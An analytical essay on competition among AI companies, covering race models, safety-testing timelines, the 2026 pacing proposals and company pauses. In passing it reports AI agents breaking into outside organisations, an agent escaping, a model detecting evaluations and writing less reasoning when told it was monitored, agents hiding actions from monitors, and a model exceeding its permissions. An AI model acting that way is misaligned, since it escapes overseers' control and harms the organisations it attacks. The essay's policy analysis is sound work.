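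Penalties are small enough to tempt a company that thinks this way. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $184 million a day, so it would earn the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 in roughly eight minutes. The New Mexico penalty and order together equal less than two days of Meta's 2025 revenue. Growth also makes late penalties smaller relative to revenue. The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay the authors was more than three months of its revenue at the time, but only about eight days' worth a year later. A start-up that expects to grow that fast has a strong incentive to break the law now and pay the penalty later.

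The number of lawsuits is much weaker evidence. Drug companies, carmakers and banks are also sued often, and a company with more customers has more people who might sue it, even if it is as careful as its competitors. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. If it gave dangerous advice to one in a million of them, that would still be more than 300 people a week. To show that AI companies are unusually lawless, critics would need to compare how often courts rule against AI companies and against other companies of similar size and reach. AI companies have had too few final rulings for that comparison.

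## Whether competition explains or excuses the risks

When critics accuse AI companies of taking too much risk, the companies often answer that a rival would take the same risk if they didn't. That may well explain their conduct, but it doesn't yet excuse it. Gambling debts may explain why a cashier stole from the till, but his employer would still be right to dismiss him.

The law sometimes excuses people who acted under pressure. Under the Model Penal Code, a person has a defence of duress if somebody threatened him with unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness couldn't have resisted. Losing customers to a competitor doesn't involve a threat of unlawful force. The Code also withholds the defence from anyone who recklessly put himself where such threats were likely, and these leaders chose to start AI companies.

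A company can make the better argument that the world is safer with it in the race than without it. If that is true, the company is justified in taking the risk and isn't reckless.

### Two games that are easy to confuse

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the example below, companies A and B must each decide whether to slow down or race. The numbers are invented, and higher ones are better for the company.

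| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by slowing down. Trust can't solve this problem, because A would race even if it were certain that B would slow down.

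Now suppose that winning the race alone is less attractive, because the winner would be rushing towards a disaster that could destroy it too. Game theorists call the result an assurance game:

| Assurance game | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Here A wants to slow down if B does, and races only because it fears being left behind. Let p be the probability that B slows down. A's expected payoff is 4p from slowing down and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from racing, so slowing down is better whenever p is above one half.

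The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to punish racing, and with these numbers any penalty of more than 1 point would be enough. In the assurance game, the companies need only good evidence about each other, such as reports from inspectors they both trust. If governments treat a prisoner's dilemma as an assurance game, they will get an agreement that somebody soon breaks. If they make the opposite mistake, they may spend years on a system of penalties when inspections would have worked.

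The leaders may not all want the same outcome. Dario Amodei, who sees a 25% chance of disaster, has good reason to prefer a joint slowdown to winning alone, but an executive who thinks the danger is imaginary would rather win. One such executive can prevent the cooperation possible in an assurance game, where each player would slow down if the rest did, because the others know that he will race whatever they do. Inspections would only confirm that he is racing, so even leaders who sincerely want to slow down may need a law that binds him.

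### A mathematical model of the race

These games treat safety as all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each team choose how careful to be. The paper came out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute two years before OpenAI was founded.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so a team can make up for lower capability by dropping precautions. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Teams also have a level of enmity *e* towards one another. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

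Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

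*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

with a maximum of 1. If *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1, two teams will be completely safe, while five teams will each choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster. The model's formulas for the other cases give these risks, with the same *μ* and *e*:

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
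| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge about capabilities increases the risk because a team can see how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. When all capabilities are public, the leading team keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. If enmity between teams is at its maximum, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the second team chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk.

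Adding teams usually raises the risk, but Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can lower it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than the speed gained from carelessness. In that situation only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat many others than to beat one.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model's teams choose only once, can't make agreements and never find that careful work improves the product. Still, anyone who founds another AI company should worry about the model's result on the number of teams. The leaders also have some control over enmity. In the model, halving it cuts the risk for five teams that know nothing from 60% to 20%. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, whatever its merits, has presumably added to the enmity.

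### Does rivalry shorten safety testing?

Competition has damaged safety in other industries. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes how Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max while under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

The most cited evidence about AI is a Financial Times report from April 2025. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that staff and outside groups now had days to test new models, down from months. The sources blamed pressure to compete. Some testers of o3, a model due for release that month, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 had six months to do so, and said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

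OpenAI answered that automated tests and other efficiencies had made the work faster, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Anonymous accounts deserve caution, but OpenAI accepted that testing had become shorter and disputed only that it had become worse. METR also wrote, under its own name, that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time before the model's release. The change in speed is therefore well established, but its cause is less certain. OpenAI was also releasing models more often, and a small improvement on a tested model may need less testing than a new model.

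The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 led to a more direct accusation of rushing to beat a rival. Florida claims that OpenAI squeezed the testing into a week to get ahead of Google. The claim is based partly on a Washington Post report from July 2024, which relied on unnamed employees. OpenAI told the newspaper that it hadn't cut corners on safety, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An unnamed member of the testing team said that they had finished the tests but that this was not the best way to work.

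That September, The Wall Street Journal reported that a later analysis had found GPT-4o too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards, but OpenAI's published assessment rated the model's persuasiveness "medium", low enough for release under the company's rules. The launch is good evidence that a deadline made safety work harder, but weak evidence that OpenAI released a model it should have held back.

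More recently, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), outside testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. In about half of the tests Astra could tell that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. When the testers told it that somebody was reading its chain of thought, the written record of its reasoning, it wrote much less. More time might not have solved either problem, but a company that was free to wait could have held the release until there were better tests. Rodriguez thinks OpenAI didn't wait because each week's delay lets competitors win customers, investors and researchers.

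Competition explains much of the companies' haste, but much less about the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing a research model that it never intended to sell, and it could have monitored the test better without delaying any product by much.

### The excuse, premise by premise

The leaders' best defence goes like this:

1. If we stayed out, others would build powerful AI anyway.
2. We are more careful than they are.
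3. Being in front lets us make the whole race safer.
4. Therefore our joining the race lowers the total risk.

The first premise is hard to deny in 2026, when at least five American companies and several Chinese ones are competing. Amodei relied on it in his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi complained that Amodei ended up saying "flat out that others will go ahead regardless" and reaffirming his commitment to racing. But when and how others would build it matters more than whether they would. A company that helps create a danger can't excuse itself by saying that others would have created it later.

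The second premise can't be true of everyone who believes it. Musk helped found OpenAI because he didn't trust Google with AI. Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, and Musk later founded xAI partly because he no longer trusted OpenAI. Each time, people who thought the existing companies too careless added another competitor. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit". The Future of Life Institute's graders ranked Anthropic first, though with a C+. Anthropic's models also broke into three organisations during badly configured tests.

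For the third premise, Amodei relies on what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices push the others to copy them. In November he said that when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but points out that Anthropic could use it from second place. Anthropic would still need to be good enough to attract people its rivals wanted, but that is a weaker requirement than being in front.

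Some safety measures have spread by example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic's. But when the companies loosened their promises to pause, they added exceptions that apply if a rival is careless, so they can also follow one another in weakening their commitments.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because they leave out how joining affects everyone else's speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe is 20% likely if a company stays out and 15% likely if it joins and leads, before counting its rivals' reaction. Rivals will react to a new competitor by hurrying, and hurried companies make more mistakes. If the extra haste adds 7 points of risk, the total is 22%, which is worse than if the company had stayed out. Joining lowers the risk only if the haste adds less than 5 points.

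The company also has to allow for the chance that it won't lead. If its chance of leading is only 40%, joining lowers the risk by an average of 2 points (40% of 5), before counting any haste it causes. If that haste adds more than 2 points, joining raises the risk overall. A company that has raised billions by telling investors it will win is poorly placed to estimate its chance of leading.

This calculation can look reasonable to each founder and still increase the risk when several act on it. Suppose four founders each believe they would cut the risk from 20% to 15% by leading, but add 3 points by joining. Each expects to reduce the risk by 2 points overall. But only one of them can lead, while all four add to the haste. Even if the leader is as careful as it promised to be, the risk rises from 20% to 27% (15% plus 12 points).

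### Did OpenAI and Anthropic speed up the race?

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit, contains the first premise of the excuse and most of the second.

OpenAI then pushed Google to move faster. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, in 2017, and by 2021 the company had a chatbot, LaMDA, that it was reluctant to release. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch. In February 2023 Satya Nadella, whose company Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance",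 an unusually frank admission that he wanted to make a rival hurry.

Altman wrote that month that the safest path was to start soon and progress slowly, partly because more computing power would be available for a sudden leap if the start came later. This is a serious argument, and if it is right, some of the added speed was a benefit. But a year later The Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's production of chips, and more chips would remove the limit that was supposed to keep progress slow.

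Anthropic's case is harder to judge. It had a working version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and chose not to release it. But The Atlantic reported in November 2023, from interviews with current and former employees, that OpenAI's leaders rushed to release ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If that is right, Anthropic helped set off the AI boom without releasing anything. In the racing model, too, an additional team increases the danger even if it doesn't intend to.

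Anthropic has since become one of the leaders. In 2023 it told potential investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic is "currently winning that AI race". thezvi argues that Anthropic's racing towards superintelligence induces others to do the same.

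OpenAI's founding almost certainly accelerated the race, and Anthropic's probably did. Nobody can show whether this added more risk than better safety work removed, because nobody knows what Google would have done without them. That uncertainty weakens the excuse more than the accusation, because a company that exposes everyone to a danger should have a good reason to think its presence helps. Neither company has published an estimate of how much it speeds up its rivals.

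Competition is a better excuse for staying in the race than for starting it. If Anthropic closed, its staff and customers would probably move to competitors, and closing wouldn't undo the haste it has already caused. But Altman and Amodei helped to create the situation they now describe as a trap.

### The appeal to China

Each company can blame the risks it takes on competition from the others and from China. Amodei writes that not building AI may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He wants to limit China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and to protect American models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that democracies must keep their lead "as large as possible" so they have room to slow down.

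A lead is useful for safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. Mozilla's estimate for open-weight models suggests that America's lead is just over four months. A six-week delay would use up about a third of such a lead, so competition with China is no reason to refuse one. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two", which is far longer than that lead, so his plan works only if China also slows down or falls further behind. thezvi thinks that America's lead is larger than Amodei believes and that there are other ways to restrain China.

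The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a two-player race with four possible outcomes. Both sides may be happy to pause, or both may race. Both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat (an assurance game). Or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. Amodei's plan assumes the last outcome and tries to slow the laggard by cutting off its chips. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The newspaper therefore thinks Amodei should have written more than a single sentence about sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing. Chip limits could still gain time in the real world, even if they don't change what China wants.

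China is also a poor excuse for the race among American companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed by a month, neither would lose ground to the other, and their lead over China would shrink by only a month. The threat from China might justify keeping America ahead, but it doesn't justify launching a chatbot the day before Google's event.

### The staff letter and Amodei's essay

Employees of the competing companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They wrote that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and that society might need the option to buy time. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing down, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford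 of the AI Policy Network said that many of the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A copy of the signatures in akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, lists 1,134 people on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The named signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reports a rough count by company, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

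| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Most employees didn't sign, so the letter doesn't show what the typical employee believes. But many senior people did, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The companies' support makes the letter less of a revolt than it looked, and harder for them to disown.

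Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would be necessary but that failing to plan for one "would be negligent". Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter was far too mild. He compared AI to a bridge that some experts said had a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation and others said had more than a 90% chance. He argued that officials would close such a bridge at once, and that its engineers would look foolish if they began a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. The letter was mild on purpose, because a blunter one would have had fewer signers.

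Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly and that building AI too fast "is reckless". He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

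He also explained why he had opposed a pause in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models can misbehave in interesting ways, so researchers could use extra time well. This argument is reasonable for alignment research but less convincing for other work people might have done during a pause, such as writing laws or building the means to verify a slowdown, which were missing three years later, according to the staff letter.

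His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so they can check its practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk posted "Dario is right" but promised nothing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Donald Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an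 attempt to preserve American dominance.

### Is it free to promise to stop if everyone stops?

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) compared Amodei's essay with Jacob Coxon's resignation days earlier. The two men agreed about the danger, but the only step Amodei committed Anthropic to take alone was to let others observe its work, and slowing down depended on somebody else. A cynic would add that a leader can safely offer to stop on a condition he expects never to be met.

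How much a company risks by making such an offer depends on who has to accept it. Suppose a company promises to stop if four rivals do, and each rival is 80% likely to agree, independently of the others. All four will agree about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the company has a substantial chance of having to stop. If one of the four is only 5% likely to agree, that chance drops below 3%, and the company risks very little by promising. With Trump and the Global Times both hostile, a promise that depends on America and China agreeing is now much closer to the second case. A company could make its offer more credible by requiring most of its important rivals to stop instead of all of them.

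The companies can fairly argue, as Anthropic does, that stopping alone might hand the lead to someone worse. An honest player in an assurance game would offer to stop if the others did, but so would a dishonest player in a prisoner's dilemma, because the offer sounds responsible and commits him to nothing until the others move. Anthropic did announce a training delay of its own on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

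They also point to antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat an agreed slowdown as a restriction of output. A "naked" restriction, one with no purpose except to limit production, would be illegal however good the companies' motives were. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from a society of engineers, which claimed that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

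Antitrust law does not stop companies from doing safety research together while each sets its own timetable. Holland & Knight thinks a court would view that very differently from an agreement on pace. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* repeats the charge that joint pacing would create a cartel. An exemption that let the companies settle their pace in private would be dangerous, since they could use the same meetings to protect their profits. A law that limited every frontier developer would avoid this problem, because no company would need to agree with a competitor. Amodei himself calls regulation the most effective way to pace AI. Antitrust is therefore a good reason for a company not to sign a private pact, but not a reason to keep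 racing on its own or to lobby for a weak law.

Verification is the hardest obstacle. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Amodei compares his proposed limit on AI's self-improvement to the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet missiles. Satellites could count missile silos, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

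Embedded evaluators could see the difference, at least in companies that let them in. But thezvi finds that the companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative says Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which would give Accenture a strong reason to please its client. An evaluator chosen and paid by a public body would reassure rivals more.

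None of these obstacles prevents a company from publishing the terms on which it would stop, but the Future of Life Institute found no company that had done so. A company would give up very little by publishing its terms until its rivals accepted them, so it can't easily blame competition for not doing so.

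## Pauses and withheld models as evidence of good faith

No company has published the conditions under which it would stop, but several paused or withheld models in 2026 without waiting for their rivals to do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offers such choices as proof of Anthropic's sincerity, writing that at many points "we have given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". These sacrifices are stronger evidence of sincerity if a purely self-interested company would not have made them.

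### How a sacrifice can reveal a motive

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained why employers might value a degree even if it taught nothing useful. If weak candidates find studying harder, fewer of them will finish, so employers can infer something about a candidate from the degree. Similarly, an action can be evidence of a company's good faith if companies acting in bad faith would find it harder to take.

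Suppose that holding back a model costs a company *C* in lost profit and earns it *B* in reputation, lower legal risk and loyal staff. A leader who cares only about profit will hold back if *B* is greater than *C*. A leader who also cares about safety, and values the extra safety at *V*, will hold back if *B* + *V* is greater than *C*. The act therefore distinguishes the two leaders only when

*B* < *C* < *B* + *V*

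If a delay costs a company $800 million and brings it $500 million in benefits, only a leader who values the added safety at more than $300 million will accept it. If the benefits come to $1 billion, a purely self-interested leader will delay too.

Outsiders rarely know these amounts, so they have to think in probabilities. Suppose an observer initially thinks a leader is equally likely to be sincere or cynical, and that a sincere leader would make a certain sacrifice 80% of the time. If a cynic would make it 40% of the time, seeing the sacrifice should raise the observer's confidence that the leader is sincere from 50% to 67%. If a cynic would make it only 10% of the time, that confidence should rise to 89%.

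Four questions help to judge how likely a cynic would have been to do the same:

1. What did the act cost?
2. Did it come before outside pressure?
3. Would a company seeking only profit have done it?
4. Could outsiders verify it?

Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in the summer of 2022 does well on the second question, because hardly anyone outside the industry was watching. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimated in 2024 that the decision had probably cost the company billions of dollars. But nobody knew that summer how popular ChatGPT would be, so Amodei probably expected to give up much less.

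### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million and let the military use Claude on classified networks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors.

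The contract was worth about one day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but the label could have cost far more. Anthropic's finance chief told a court in March that the government's actions might reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. He had a reason to stress the damage, since Anthropic was seeking an injunction, but his statement was sworn. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month.

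A company that wanted only profit would probably have signed, and within hours OpenAI agreed to supply classified networks. The quarrel did make Claude the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, but Amodei could hardly have counted on that, and few companies would choose to make an enemy of the federal government for publicity. Self-interest could still have played a part, since some of Anthropic's staff might have left if he had given in.

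The refusal is weaker evidence about how Anthropic handles catastrophic risk. Its leaders were prepared to lose money over how soldiers used Claude, but two days before Amodei's answer they had withdrawn the company's promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models.

### Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it generally. Instead, it gave the model to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in free use, so that they could fix flaws before criminals found them. Anthropic gave up whatever other customers would have paid for its best model. No law required this, and Anthropic made the decision three months before the Hugging Face attack.

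Profit could explain part of the decision. Victims of a hacker who used Mythos might have sued Anthropic, and the free credits introduced some very rich companies to the product. Calling a model too dangerous to sell may also impress investors. The restriction is still better evidence of good faith than most of what followed, because Anthropic acted before anyone had seen an AI company's agents attack an outsider on a large scale.

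Google was already under pressure when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted access at first. Twelve days earlier, after The Wall Street Journal made inquiries, it had disclosed that Gemini had hacked into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. NPR's November account of such break-ins listed none by Google's systems, but Google's disclosure supports OpenAI's claim that every major laboratory has the problem.

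Companies often give a new model to a few customers first, to find faults or save computing power, so Argon's restricted launch reveals little about motive. Google didn't slow down for long either. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Meta's motive for holding back a model is also unclear. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but weeks earlier Meta had admitted that a Muse model had broken into another company during a test.

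### Pauses after the summer's break-ins

OpenAI paused some of its work twice after the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the attack and early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, on models it meant to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. That run began ten days after the announcement.

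The second pause followed an agent's escape on 20 September and ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so for three weeks outsiders could reasonably have believed that the pause was still on. OpenAI had meanwhile cited the pause in answer to Florida's request for an injunction, which the state made three days before training resumed.

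OpenAI used the pause well. It set teams of AI agents to break out of its test systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models some internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. But outsiders can't confirm everything OpenAI says about its defences. METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

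OpenAI hasn't said how much either pause cost. It says it has moved 5% to 10% of its computing power to safety work. The company has grown so much that this could easily be more than the 20% of its 2023 computing power that it once pledged.

A company that cared only about profit would probably have paused as well. If OpenAI had carried on and its agents had attacked someone else, California would have had a much stronger case for recklessness. OpenAI's researchers were also unhappy and could easily find work at a competitor, so calming them had commercial value.

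OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is a little harder to explain as self-interest. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, and OpenAI's researchers raised concerns. Business customers wouldn't want such an agent, and OpenAI might have had to pay for the damage it did. But the company had released the earlier Astra even though outside testers couldn't tell whether it was safe, and it could have taken the same risk again. On 18 November, OpenAI was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back.

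Anthropic's pauses in August also followed break-ins by its own models. It suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, which probably slowed its progress. It also halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability, but this is harder to count as a sacrifice, because such tests cost money and can delay a release, and without them a company knows less about what it has built.

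### OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026

Ghaffary and Metz's *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to go public. Within days, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing as fears about AI safety grew, according to a headline in Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*.

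OpenAI's decision to delay going public postponed a chance to raise a great deal of money, and anyone can see that the company kept to it. Staying private also spares Altman from reassuring shareholders every quarter while he slows development. But the delay is weak evidence of motive, because a profit-seeking company might have waited too. OpenAI would have had to describe the Hugging Face attack and its legal troubles in a prospectus, and investors could have sued over anything it left out.

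### The statements of 30 November

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November. Amodei announced on the last day of the month that it would begin in January at the earliest, and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by then. He said no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. Small research projects are continuing.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that dozens of technical employees had already moved to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run models. More than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, are following. This second group is roughly 2% of Anthropic's staff, which numbers about 5,600 judging by the LinkedIn figures thezvi used to count the signers of July's open letter.

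Amodei wrote that six weeks is "very substantial in a race" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. The financial cost is harder to estimate. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $7.7 billion in six weeks. If the new model would raise sales by a tenth, a six-week delay would postpone roughly $770 million of revenue. The true cost could be lower, since Anthropic can use the idle chips to serve customers, or much higher if a rival gets ahead.

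The delay will slow AI less than it may seem. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks of the year, Anthropic would advance almost 1.8 times as fast as it did a year earlier.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and has limited the use of one model inside the company. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that this caused "costly delays". Holding back finished models could cost more than delaying the next one, because customers would pay for them now. But Anthropic's customers weren't short of new products, since the company had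 announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

The third measure, which is still a trial, is a 14-day wait. After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait that long before using the model to make the next one more capable. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), safety and security teams can use the model in the meantime if Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe for internal use. The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps to build its successor. It probably slows research only a little, since older models can still be used. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long as his own company is waiting.

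The November delay came 11 days after Anthropic sold its shares, so it can't have been "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", which is how some readers dismissed Amodei's September essay, as Alberto noted. A cynic might instead suspect the company of keeping bad news quiet until after the sale, since it had meant to start training that month. Knowing when Anthropic decided to wait would settle the question.

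Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, which added about $3.5 billion to the value of each founder's remaining stake. If Anthropic feared that the delay would upset investors, it was wrong. The delay may not have caused the rise, because investors also noticed Amodei's remark that Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it bought from others, and shares in Salesforce and Adobe fell. But a costly signal depends on how much a leader expects to lose, and Amodei could not have known that investors would react so well.

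The delay also has another commercial purpose. Anthropic is using part of it to protect its model weights, some of its most valuable assets, from theft. But it could have improved security while training continued, as companies usually do, so its decision to stop training is harder to attribute to profit.

Altman's post that day changed his tone without sacrificing anything. He wrote that limiting superintelligence was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", and that although he loves technological acceleration, "I love people more", NDTV Profit reported. The one new step OpenAI announced was to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. The figures will help rivals judge how fast OpenAI is improving, but they will also advertise any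 lead it has, and outsiders can't check them without access to the models.

### Letting outsiders in

In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

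Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

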